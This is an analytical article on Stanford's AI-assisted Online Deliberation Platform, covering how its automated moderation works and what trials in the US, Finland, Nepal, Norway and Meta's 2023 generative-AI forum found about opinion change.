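# The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform and AI-moderated deliberative polling

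## How a deliberative poll works and what the software does in place of a moderator

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is browser software for small-group video discussions without a human moderator. Timers, a speaking queue, on-screen prompts and group votes handle most of a moderator's tasks, with some help from language software. Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy describes it on its *Online Deliberation Platform* page as a joint project with the university's Crowdsourced Democracy Team, which had earlier built voting software for city budgets. Organisers have used the platform in classrooms and public consultations, but its developers designed it for deliberative polls, and many of its features make sense only in that context.

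### The deliberative poll

An ordinary opinion poll records what people already think, and on many policy questions they have thought little. In 1988 James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed polling a random sample, having the same people study and discuss the issue, and then polling them again. The second set of answers estimates what the whole public would think if it had the time and motive to consider the matter. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. In a 2009 poll in Poznań, Poland, the share of participants who wanted a private operator for the football stadium rose from 28% to 48%, and support for city financing fell from 27% to 7%.

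In a deliberative poll, pollsters first draw a representative sample and survey it. An advisory committee with members from different sides of the issue sets the agenda and, as Fishkin describes it, writes briefing materials that aim for a balanced account of the debate. Participants read these materials, then meet in small groups to discuss the proposals and draft questions. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in a plenary session. Finally, participants retake the original survey confidentially.

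Opinions can drift over those weeks for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a heat wave or an election campaign, so many polls include a control group that answers the same surveys but does not deliberate. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 43% in the control group. The estimated effect of the event is the difference-in-differences, (55 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 12 percentage points, rather than 15. This estimate covers the whole event, including the briefing and experts, so it cannot isolate the effect of the discussion.

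A deliberative poll estimates what individuals think, so participants, unlike jurors, never have to agree on anything. Pressure to agree would distort the estimate. Groups can converge because their members want to get along, or move toward the views of their richer and better educated members. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises the rules that Fishkin's centre gives its human moderators, who must not express opinions, ask for a show of hands, add outside information, or correct statements, even false ones.

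Deliberative polls are expensive to run in person. Fishkin's centre organised over 50 face-to-face polls between 1990 and 2017. A typical one brought 200 to 300 people to one place and had to pay for travel, a venue and trained facilitators. Ordinary video calls would remove the travel but still need a moderator for every ten or so people. Alice Siu, the centre's associate director, described the problem in *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. She said the dream was to have hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, and that training thousands of moderators for this would be too hard. She and Fishkin teamed up with Ashish Goel, a Stanford professor of management science and engineering. Two of his doctoral students, Sukolsak Sakshuwong and Lodewijk Gelauff, led the software development and experiments, and a 2018 seed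 grant from HAI paid for work on the AI parts.

Small pilots began that year. The first event with more than 100 participants, on solar power in Tokyo, took place in April 2020. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) reported that a Japanese poll on the platform performed on par with an earlier one with human moderators. By December 2025 over 30,000 people had taken part, and Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants each. The largest, which Stanford ran with Meta in December 2022, put 7,863 people from 32 countries into 890 rooms. The list includes educational exercises as well as deliberative polls. It also counts everyone the software assigned to a room, so its figures are higher than published samples. For the US climate poll of September 2021, the list counts 1,262 participants, while Fishkin and his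 co-authors analysed 962 deliberators in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*.

Moving online also has drawbacks. Attendance is harder to predict because people at home can easily drop out, and some invitees lack a quiet room or the confidence to use the software. The developers also admit that they have found no substitute for the coffee break.

### One room, from arrival to the last agenda item

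Participants open a link shortly before the start. The software picks at random from those who have arrived and fills one room at a time, up to a size the organiser has set. In early pilots, groups of 8 to 15 people seemed to work best. Because people are assigned on arrival, the organiser doesn't need to know in advance how many invitees will turn up. The assignment is not quite random, though, because latecomers tend to end up together in the last rooms.

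After an optional welcome video and some instructions, people introduce themselves and try out the buttons. A recorded voice then introduces the first agenda item, usually a policy proposal, and the main arguments for and against appear beside the video.

Each participant's microphone stays muted until they click "Request to Speak". If no one else is talking, the software opens the microphone, enlarges the speaker's picture and starts a 45-second countdown. Otherwise, the participant joins a queue that everyone can see. A speaker who wants to continue after 45 seconds joins the back of the queue. The developers considered a weighted queue that would have spread speaking time slightly more evenly, but chose the simpler one because early tests showed a preference for an order that people could follow. The "Interrupt Speaker" button immediately opens a second microphone for 15 seconds and pauses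 the speaker's countdown. The interrupter then can't use the button again for another 15 seconds. People mostly use it to report sound problems or ask for clarification.

A human moderator draws out quiet people in front of everybody, while the platform does it privately with a speaking nudge, an on-screen prompt that invites the person to speak and points to the button. When the whole room has been silent for 20 seconds (30 in an earlier version), everyone gets a nudge. A participant who hasn't spoken for a set period, typically 180 seconds, gets one individually. The software picks the wording at random from up to 20 texts. Some use the person's name, and some quote an argument from the briefing that the group has hardly discussed.

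The software's nudges modestly increase requests to speak. Since 2022 it has skipped a random share of them, typically 15%, which creates a continuous randomised trial. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) compares 27,899 nudges to individuals with 5,222 skipped ones. People asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4% of the nudges and 6.4% of the skipped ones, a relative increase of 65%, or about one extra request for every 25 nudges. The first nudge to a person worked best, at around 15%, and the effect had disappeared by the fourth. Because the comparison covers only 30 seconds, it doesn't show whether nudges produce contributions that people would never have made or only bring them forward by a minute.

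Groups set their own pace, within limits. Anyone can click "Move On", which opens a private vote, and the room advances if more than half of the responses, and at least two people, are in favour. The limits come from a running time budget. At the start of each item the software takes the time left in the session, sets aside 15 minutes for writing questions to the experts, and divides the rest among the remaining items in proportion to the durations that the organiser gave them. If *T* is the time to divide and *d* stands for those durations, item *i* gets

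*T* × *d*ᵢ / (*d*ᵢ + … + *d*ₙ).

An hour in a discussion room leaves roughly 40 minutes for discussion, after 15 minutes for questions and about five for audio instructions. If three items share 39 of those minutes equally, ignoring the seconds lost between items, the first gets 13 minutes. If the group votes to move on after 9, the other two items get 15 minutes each. If the group stays on the item, the software prompts it after 11.7 minutes (90% of the item's time) to say whether it has covered the arguments, and a second prompt follows at 13 minutes (100%). At 15.6 minutes (120%), the software stops taking new requests to speak, lets the people already in the queue finish, and moves the group to the next item. The two remaining items then get 11.7 minutes each. The last item ends at 100% of its time.

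At 45 seconds a turn, 39 minutes is enough for at most 52 full turns, or about five for each person in a room of ten.

### Choosing questions for the experts

In the final 15 minutes, each participant may write one question for the plenary session. Everyone ranks the questions, and the group discusses them starting with the most popular, because time may run out. During the discussion of each question, its author edits the wording. About three minutes before the end, the participants rank the questions again to pick one, and then once more to pick a second. The separate second vote lets them avoid sending two versions of the same question.

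Each of these rankings uses a Borda score, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in a ranking. With three questions, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three people rank the questions A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Question A scores 3 × 2 = 6, B scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C scores 2 × 1 = 2. B wins, although a majority put A first. The rule favours a question that nearly everyone would like answered over one that some people rank first and others rank last.

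If 20 rooms each propose two questions, the panel receives 40 but has time to answer perhaps 5 to 15. Traditionally, a human moderator chose which ones to ask. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) tested how well the chosen questions, or slate, represented the participants, using a standard from voting theory called justified representation. With *n* participants and *k* slots, a group of *n*/*k* people is big enough to deserve one slot. A slate fails if participants proposed a question that every member of some group at least that large values more than anyone in the group values any question on the slate. If the largest group neglected in this way has *c* members, the slate's score is *c* × *k*/*n*. Lower is better, and a score above 1 is a failure.

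The researchers examined 12 panels from three deliberations held in 2023 and 2024, and the moderators' slates failed in six of them. One panel had 57 participants and 8 question slots, so a group of about seven was large enough to earn a question. The moderator's slate passed with a score of 0.842, meaning the largest neglected group had six members. The worst case had 293 participants and 11 slots. Its score of 2.234 implies a neglected group of about 60, when 27 would have been enough to earn a slot.

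De and colleagues then tried two alternatives. An optimisation program picked the best possible set from the participants' own questions and, by design, always passed. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote new questions that summarised the submitted ones. GPT-4o's average score was better than the moderator's in ten panels and worse in two, and in three panels its average was above 1. The best of 100 GPT-4o slates beat the moderator's in every panel. It beat the optimiser's in three panels, tied in three and lost in six.

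These margins probably overstate the software's advantage. The optimiser and the best-of-100 selection both targeted the score used in the comparison, while the moderators worked without a score and may have cared about other things, such as whether an expert could answer the question. The researchers also inferred what each participant wanted from how similar in meaning a question was to the participant's own, and did not check this with the participants. Still, these limitations do not easily explain a neglected group of 60. Since April 2025 the platform has offered organisers a tool of this kind, which can build a slate from submitted or AI-written questions within minutes, so participants can go straight from their rooms to the plenary session.

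### Which parts are AI

Turn-taking, timing and voting follow fixed rules and don't need AI. The group votes on what the rules don't cover. AI speech recognition produces a live transcript. Other software scores each contribution for toxicity and relevance, and tracks which briefing arguments the group has discussed so that the platform can nudge it to consider one it has missed. The only other use of AI during an event is to group questions for the panel.

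The developers do not let these scores alone decide how to handle abusive speech. In the 2020 design that Stanford HAI described, a high toxicity score triggered a poll of the other participants, and a majority could cut the speaker off for a few minutes. Now a high score or a match on a list of banned words triggers a poll, and the software flags the result to human supervisors, who decide what to do. They can message a participant, mute one temporarily or block one permanently. They can also watch any room unseen. "Without a human moderator" therefore means that no person moderates from inside the room, though supervisors outside it each watch many rooms.

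*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and his co-authors, calls the platform "AI-Assisted" rather than AI-facilitated because the group makes the decisions at crucial points. For example, participants vote on whether they have covered a proposal's pros and cons. The developers also avoided giving the software a moderator's personality, since they wanted participants to talk to one another and run the discussion themselves. The HAI headline uses the word "chatbot", which suggests much more conversation than the recorded prompts provide.

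Language models can be used more freely after an event, when their mistakes can no longer disturb the discussion. Gelauff and colleagues had eight research assistants and GPT-4, an OpenAI model since superseded, rate 30 statements from 1 to 5 on four qualities: supporting examples, new ideas, building on earlier statements, and likely benefit to the discussion that follows. They treated the average of the other human raters' scores as the right answer. GPT-4 came closer to that average than single raters did, but the average of three raters came closer than GPT-4 on all four qualities. The standard is imprecise, because the human raters agreed with each other only weakly to moderately. GPT-4 also scored supporting examples 0.64 points lower than they did on average. It rated statements that followed a nudge no worse than statements that followed a skipped nudge, so the extra contributions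 do not appear to be filler.

### The alternative: a language model that writes the consensus

Another line of research gives the language model a much larger role. In the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, participants write down their opinions and never speak to each other. One model drafts possible statements of the group's common ground, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election picks a winner. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. Participants endorsed the results more than statements by human mediators, and the groups ended less divided than they began. These findings are a strong argument for using the system when an organisation quickly needs a text people can sign up to. A room on the Stanford platform produces no such text, only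 two questions and a set of survey answers.

The case for Stanford's design is that no machine has to interpret what the group meant. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, accept the Habermas Machine result but argue that a mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct is unfit for a binding public process, however well it performs, just as an accurate vote count would be unfit if nobody could audit it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) also cites evidence that language-model summaries of deliberations under-represent minority voices. The problem may depend on the system, since Tessler and colleagues found that theirs gave minorities roughly fair weight at first and too much after the revision.

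The objection from Syed and colleagues is somewhat weaker here because deliberative polls are usually advisory. It still applies slightly to Stanford's platform, because participants can see the queue and the clock but cannot work out why a classifier flagged a sentence or why a generated question replaced their own.

### The missing nudges of 2025

Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong report, in a list of software changes at the end of their account, that a fault caused the platform to log speaking nudges as shown without displaying them from February 2025 to February 2026. Thirteen of the 54 large deliberations are dated within that period, and those thirteen had about 6,400 participants in total. They include a trial in Nepal and the November 2025 forums on AI agents and AI wearables.

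Participants saw no nudges that year, whether the nudges were logged as "sent" or "skipped", so finding no difference between the two groups would not be evidence against nudging. The count of nudges per participant is equally useless for those months. The 2024 results on nudging are unaffected because their data end in March 2024. The opinion surveys from the affected year are still valid, but they reflect discussion without one of the automated moderator's main tools, so nudges cannot explain balanced participation in those rooms.

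A difference in participation between that year and the year before could have several causes, because the developers also replaced the video system in March 2025 and the speech recognition model in April, and the topics and participants changed from event to event.

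## The 2021 climate poll and the trials against human moderators

In September 2021, 962 Americans met in 104 rooms on the platform to discuss climate and energy policy. The event, America in One Room: Climate and Energy, was the largest deliberative poll at the time. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* and argue that software could extend organised deliberation from samples to the wider public.

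### How opinions moved

NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the deliberators and a control group of 661 as separate samples from one national panel, then weighted the two groups to match. Both groups answered the survey in early August 2021, in late September, and again a year later. This design is weaker than randomly assigning volunteers to the two groups, because people who agree to a weekend of discussion may differ from people who agree only to fill in questionnaires. Weighting corrects only for traits the researchers measured.

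Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions, nearly always toward doing more about climate change. By the end, majorities of Republicans supported "serious action to reduce greenhouse gases" and much faster adoption of renewable energy. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

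The count of 66 compares participants' answers only with their own earlier answers. A harder test used the 27 questions on which at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of a 0-to-10 scale. The researchers flipped the scale where necessary, so that 0 always meant most favourable to climate action and 10 least favourable, and averaged each person's 27 answers into a policy score. Participants moved significantly relative to the control group on 22 of the 27 questions. A stricter filter, which also required most Democrats and most Republicans to be on opposite sides of the question, left nine questions and gave similar but noisier results.

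How far people moved depended on where they began. In the authors' simplest regression, the difference-in-differences for a person with starting score *s* is

0.226 − 0.170 × *s*.

That is about −0.1 for someone who starts at 2 and −1.1 for someone who starts at 8, a shift of more than a point toward climate action. The participant who starts at 8 moved about 1.6 points in total, but a similar person in the control group moved 0.4 without any discussion, probably because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

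The six-point gap between those two participants therefore narrows by about one point more than it would have without the event, and nearly all of that movement comes from the person at 8. Fishkin and colleagues call this depolarization, which they define as the two parties' average positions moving closer together, whether one party moves or both. They also count cases in which both parties end up on the same side of the midpoint, even if the distance between them has not shrunk. The definition is reasonable as a measure of distance, but "depolarization" suggests a compromise, and here Republicans mostly moved toward Democrats. One-sided persuasion would produce the same numbers. The balanced briefing and panels, and the Democrats' shift on nuclear power, are evidence against that explanation but don't rule it out.

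The paper attributes participants' changes in policy views to changes in their beliefs. Agreement with four statements presented as factual, such as that human emissions cause warming, rose most among people who initially opposed climate action. Participants whose beliefs and worries stayed the same moved no further on policy than the control group did. That fits the explanation, but the same questionnaires measured beliefs and policy views, so changes in policy views could also have led to changes in beliefs. One of the four statements is a forecast that warming will threaten human life within a century, and some people may have agreed with it only to express support for action.

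### Votes a year later

In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, both groups answered survey questions about which party they wanted to control Congress and how much each of nine issues mattered to their vote. To find out if deliberation had produced voters who act on their policy priorities, Fishkin and colleagues tested whether the link between caring about climate and wanting a Democratic Congress was stronger among participants than in the control group.

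Deliberation seems to have brought participants' party preferences into line with how much they cared about climate, and did not simply help the Democrats. In the control group, after adjustment for party and other traits, people who cared a lot about climate were hardly more likely to want Democratic control than people who didn't. Participants who rated climate as most important were 10% more likely to support Democratic control than similar people in the control group, and those who still gave it no weight were 23% less likely.

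The evidence is weaker than the printed figures suggest, because the reported interaction of 0.717 is almost certainly a misprint. With the reported standard error of 0.079, it would be nine standard errors from zero, yet the authors mark it as significant only at the 5% level. It would also mean that, among people who rated climate at 10, participants had about 300 times the odds of supporting Democratic control, but the authors' graph shows a 10% difference. A value between about 0.16 and 0.20 would fit both the significance level and the graph.

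The authors ran the same analysis for crime and for threats to democracy, which nobody had discussed at the event. If deliberation had merely made people more political, these issues should show the same interaction. Neither did. The estimates were 0.075 for crime and 0.057 for democracy, both well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but if the true figure for climate is near 0.18, it is only about one standard error above the figure for crime, which is too little to establish that the two issues behaved differently.

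The comparison is also problematic because people rated the importance of climate after the event, which may have changed who gave it a high rating. Participants and controls with the same rating may therefore be different kinds of people. The survey also recorded preferences before the election, while the authors' hypothesis is about how people vote.

To explain how one weekend of deliberation could have an effect a year later, Fishkin and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a direct part and an indirect part that works through an intermediate variable. If deliberation raises belief in climate change by *a* points, and each extra point of belief raises the importance of climate to a person's vote by *b*, the indirect effect is *a* × *b*. Using the change in belief over the event as the intermediate variable, they estimate an indirect effect of 0.07 points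 on a 0-to-10 scale, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.12. They tried six such measures of worry, belief and knowledge and counted five as significant, though the 95% interval excludes zero for only four. The largest estimate is 0.10 points, so even if this path is real, its effect is very small.

The calculation also assumes sequential ignorability, which no survey can test. The first part of this assumption is that nothing unmeasured influences both who deliberates and what happens afterwards, which random assignment can guarantee. The second is that, among people with the same treatment and background, nothing unmeasured influences both the intermediate step and the outcome. Random assignment doesn't help with this second part. For example, if a wildfire near someone's home made them more worried about climate and more inclined to vote on it, the analysis would wrongly credit part of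 the wildfire's effect to deliberation.

### Software against human moderators

The climate poll's control group did not deliberate, so the results reflect the effect of the whole event, and the automated moderator's effect cannot be separated from it. Human moderators might have produced larger, smaller or similar shifts. Fishkin and colleagues note that participants rated the platform at least as highly as people had rated projects with human moderators, but the ratings came from different groups.

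*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, the 2023 chapter in which Gelauff and colleagues presented the platform, has the same limitation. Its claim of parity is based on similar satisfaction at separate events with comparable topics and participants. This shows that people can be content without a human moderator, but the hosts, the recruitment or the year can also affect satisfaction.

A trial in Finland removed most of these differences (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*). The researchers invited 30,000 randomly chosen Finns to a "Citizens' Parliament" on four citizens' initiatives, two about drugs and two about fuel taxes. Of the 2,333 who volunteered, 671 took part in November 2023, each for one weekend. The researchers randomly assigned 237 people to the platform and the rest to human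 moderators, 234 on Zoom and 200 in a Helsinki hotel. Everyone had the same briefing and heard the same experts, and the same moderators worked on Zoom and in the hotel.

Jäske (2024), in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, a set of slides from the project, gives the average agreement with each initiative before and after the weekend, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Initiative | Platform | Zoom, human moderator | In person, human moderator |
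|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of drug consumption rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 (+0.7) | 5.4 → 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.7 → 6.7 (+1.0) |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 (+1.3) | 4.0 → 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 → 5.6 (+1.5) |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 (−0.4) | 7.3 → 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.0 → 5.2 (−1.8) |
| Abolish the tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 → 5.5 (−0.7) | 6.2 → 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.0 → 4.2 (−1.8) |

The platform's shifts on drugs fall between those of the two human-moderated groups. Its shifts on fuel are the smallest of the three, and the in-person shift on fuel prices is more than four times as large. Jäske published these averages without margins of error, before the statistical analysis was complete. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two groups of this size would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.6 points, or ±0.8 if people in the same room moderately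 influenced one another. The differences on drugs are well within that margin. The differences on fuel prices are larger than the margin, at 1.0 points between the platform and Zoom and 1.4 between the platform and the hotel. The 1.1-point difference between the platform and the hotel on the diesel tax is also larger.

These gaps would matter to a parliament, because after deliberation the platform groups still leaned toward abolishing the diesel tax, at 5.5, while the hotel groups leaned against abolishing it, at 4.2. Jäske remarks that participants found drug policy easier to discuss and fuel taxation technical and difficult. A human moderator may help most when people struggle with the material, but that is a guess based on only two topics.

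The share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose in every group, from 31% to 51% on the platform, from 32% to 58% on Zoom and from 30% to 54% in the hotel.

The groups differed most clearly in how people felt about the event. Grönlund and colleagues report that 83% of the platform group were very or fairly satisfied, against 93% on Zoom and 95% in person. The ten-point gap between the platform and Zoom has a margin of error of about six points. Only 39% of the platform group were very satisfied, compared with 46% on Zoom and 70% in person, so much of the enthusiasm seems to come from meeting in person, perhaps helped by the free meals and hotel rooms. According to Jäske, the platform group also gave the lowest ratings for feeling heard, daring to say what they really thought and having an important role. They also rated their moderator the least even-handed, even though the software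 has a visible queue and equal turns. Ratings were still high in all three groups.

### "No difference" and "equivalent"

Researchers have summarised the Finnish results more favourably than the table suggests. In a 2026 account of the platform, Gelauff and colleagues cite the trial as finding similar opinion shifts in all three settings. In the conference abstract *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund mention "slight differences" in the degree of change but conclude that the setting did not affect the outcomes. An earlier abstract with nearly the same title, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, lists equal opinion change in the three settings as one of the hypotheses.

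A small or noisy study can easily appear to confirm a hypothesis of no difference, because it will often miss a difference that exists. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say half a point, and then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. Neither abstract mentions such a test. With the rough margins above, a trial of 671 people could barely pass it even if the three groups had shifted by exactly the same amount. The Finnish trial does support the claim that opinions moved in the same direction in every setting, but the averages on the fuel questions suggest that the shifts really differed in size.

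Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes 36 workshops on AI in public services, held in 2025. The British foundation randomly assigned 280 people to meet online or in person. Attitudes shifted by similar amounts in both formats, and in-person participants enjoyed themselves slightly more, at 9.3 out of 10 against 8.8. Nesta acknowledges that its data do not prove the two formats identical. Human facilitators led both, and the online workshops used different software from Stanford's, so the experiment tested the effect of meeting online, not of replacing the moderator.

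For an organiser, the platform is a usable substitute for human moderators, but probably not an equal one. Participants learn, change their minds in the same direction and mostly like the event, though less than they would with a human moderator. Grönlund and colleagues, who want the Finnish parliament to hold such consultations regularly, value the online results, including those from the platform, chiefly because online events keep the cost reasonable. The drop in satisfaction matters little if the alternative is no consultation at all, but the fuel results are a good reason to pay for human moderators when the sample is a few hundred people and a legislature will act on the answer.

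### Nepal, Norway and who does the talking

In May 2025, Reul, Rana and colleagues (2026) tested the platform under harder conditions in Nepal, comparing in-person deliberation on agricultural policy with an audio-only version of the platform that had a different final phase. Gelauff and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the trial, say that the Finnish findings mostly held, but they give no effect sizes or margins of error. They report that 268 people used the platform in 40 rooms, so the trial was probably not precise enough to show that the two formats were equivalent.

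The climate poll also took place during the year when the nudges were missing, so if opinions did shift as much as they did in person, they shifted without that prompting. It is unknown whether working nudges would have drawn in more of the quiet participants.

In Norway, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) addressed a different weakness, the one in the climate poll's control group. They had two groups deliberate on different topics, one of them the use of AI in the public sector, and compared how the groups' opinions changed. Both groups had volunteered and used the platform, so neither willingness to take part nor experience of the software can explain why one group's views on its topic changed more than the other's. This design gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of discussing a topic, but it cannot measure the moderator's effect because both groups had the same moderator.

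Average opinions also don't show who did the talking. Critics of deliberation have long suspected that richer and better educated people dominate it, and a moderator is supposed to prevent that. *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (Kim, 2025) uses the platform's records to match what each person said, and how much, with their survey answers, and examines how social advantage related to both participation and opinion change. Such records are hard to produce for in-person discussions. But a study of platform rooms alone can show only whether advantaged people talk more there. To attribute the result to the software, researchers would need the same measurements from rooms with human moderators. The Finnish trial would be a natural place to make them because it used random assignment.

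Researchers can also test a moderator's tasks one at a time. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which small groups held ten-minute discussions with or without a bot that raised arguments nobody had mentioned. The bot widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. The Stanford platform only reminds participants of neglected arguments and leaves it to them to raise those arguments.

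Most of the studies of the platform involve people with a stake in it. Its developers wrote the parity chapter, with Fishkin and Siu among the co-authors. Fishkin and Siu also co-wrote the climate paper and the Norwegian study and took part in the Finnish project, and Gelauff is an author of the Nepali report. Kim, who wrote alone, is not among those the developers credit with building the software. However, the favorable findings do not always come from people with a stake. The least flattering figures come from the Finnish project, in which Fishkin and Siu took part, and the firmest statement that the setting made no difference comes from Herne and Grönlund, who work at Finnish universities.

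## Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began sponsoring public consultations called Community Forums in 2022. Its first large one, in December of that year, was a deliberative poll on bullying in shared virtual-reality worlds, known as the metaverse. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the current name of Fishkin's centre, reports in *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* that over 6,300 social media users from 32 countries deliberated, while a control group of similar size answered the same surveys. Support for giving platform owners access to video capture in private, members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Participants also wanted creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a course in moderation, but only 43% would have removed such spaces. Afterwards, 78% thought the members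 of their group had participated about equally.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford used the same method to ask how AI chatbots should behave toward their users. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals on the platform. They met in 166 small groups, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the event as four separate national polls, because each country had its own sample and deliberated in its own language. Meta chose the countries. The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that applies research on human behaviour, wrote educational materials, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing and provided many of the experts.

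The polling firm YouGov recruited participants from its opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys. It interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom about 5,500 were interested in the event. YouGov invited 3,974 of them to deliberate and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. Of those controls, 1,108 completed both surveys. According to *Beyond Polarization*, a reanalysis of the data by Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), this assignment was random. The design therefore improves on the 2021 climate poll, whose participants and controls came from separate samples. In 2023, everyone in the control group had also expressed interest in deliberating.

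### What participants favoured

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table shows the percentage in favour before and after the event.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
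| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
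| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

Most participants would accept a chatbot that remembers past conversations or sounds human, as long as the user knows about it. A majority already held this view about remembering past conversations before they deliberated.

Deliberation reduced the number of people who answered "don't know", so the percentage in favour could rise without opinion becoming more favourable. When asked simply whether chatbots should be humanlike, 39.4% of American participants said yes before the event and 43.4% afterwards, yet their average rating fell from 5.09 to 4.91. Spanish participants became clearly more favourable, with the share saying yes rising from 37.7% to 53.7% and the average rating from 4.80 to 5.57.

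Participants chose how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, and deliberation made them less keen on constant reminders. Among Americans, "every time the chatbot responds" was initially the most popular option, at 34%, but fell to 19%. Support for a single notice at registration rose from 30% to 39%, and support for periodic reminders from 27% to 37%. In Spain, support for a reminder with every response fell from 22% to 6%. After the event, only 3% to 5% of participants in each country thought disclosure was unnecessary.

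The answers on romance depended heavily on the wording. Another proposal would let people interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. It is at least as permissive as the proposal that mentions romance, yet it was more popular in every country. In Brazil, 64% favoured it after deliberating, compared with 38% for the one that mentioned romance. This inconsistency remained after a weekend of discussion, so neither figure should be taken as a settled public view on romantic chatbots. The Behavioral Insights Team, which analysed a sample of the discussions, reported that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against such relationships. In the surveys, opposition was slightly higher in Germany than in either country.

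Age divided the American participants most. Before the event, support for letting people use chatbots for romance, for any legal purpose, or to help with their human relationships was about 20 to 40 percentage points higher among those aged 44 and under than among older participants. Chang and colleagues found that these gaps were among the most persistent after deliberation.

### Subtracting the control group

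The changes in the table still include background drift. Take the proposal to use past conversations without informing the user. American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15, while the control group's fell from 5.14 to 4.77. The difference-in-differences is

(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.59.

The control group, which held no discussions, also showed a drop, nearly two-fifths as large as the participants'. Answering the first survey may have made them think about the issue, or they may have seen news about AI. In Brazil, the control group barely changed, and the estimated effect is −1.15. The estimates for Spain and Germany are −0.49 and −0.46, though Germany's is not statistically significant.

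Chang and colleagues make this calculation for 36 items in four countries, or 144 comparisons. Thirty are significant at the 5% level: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If the two groups had differed only by chance, about seven would have been significant. The event therefore probably changed some opinions, though several of the weaker results are likely to be flukes. Only four results are significant at the stricter 0.1% level, and three of those concern past conversations. The shift against using past conversations without the user's knowledge is the clearest, since it has the same direction in all four countries and is significant in three.

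Comparison with the control group affects the American results the most. Participants' ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 items, but only four of these changes differ significantly from the control group's. Comparing two groups adds statistical noise, so some of the other 12 changes may be real effects that the sample was too small to confirm.

Two of the 30 significant results, one in Spain and one in the United States, should be set aside. Both concern how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, a question participants answered by choosing an option rather than giving a rating. Numbering the four options from 1 (every response) to 4 (never) and counting "don't know" as 5 reproduces the published averages for participants in every country. On that scale, a person who switched from "don't know" to favouring a notice at registration would count as moving two steps toward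 more frequent reminders.

In Meta's public summary, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, the company's governance director, Broxmeyer, wrote that the deliberations increased support for using past conversations if people are informed. That holds only for Spain. In the United States, the average rating rose by 0.09 among both participants and controls, so the estimated effect is zero, and in Brazil and Germany participants' support fell slightly. The evidence is stronger for the version that also lets users delete their history, which gained support in all four countries and gained significantly more than in the control group in three. Broxmeyer also wrote that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. In the results report, 20.5 percentage points is the increase in the share of Germans who knew what a chatbot "hallucination"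 is, which is a change in knowledge rather than perspective.

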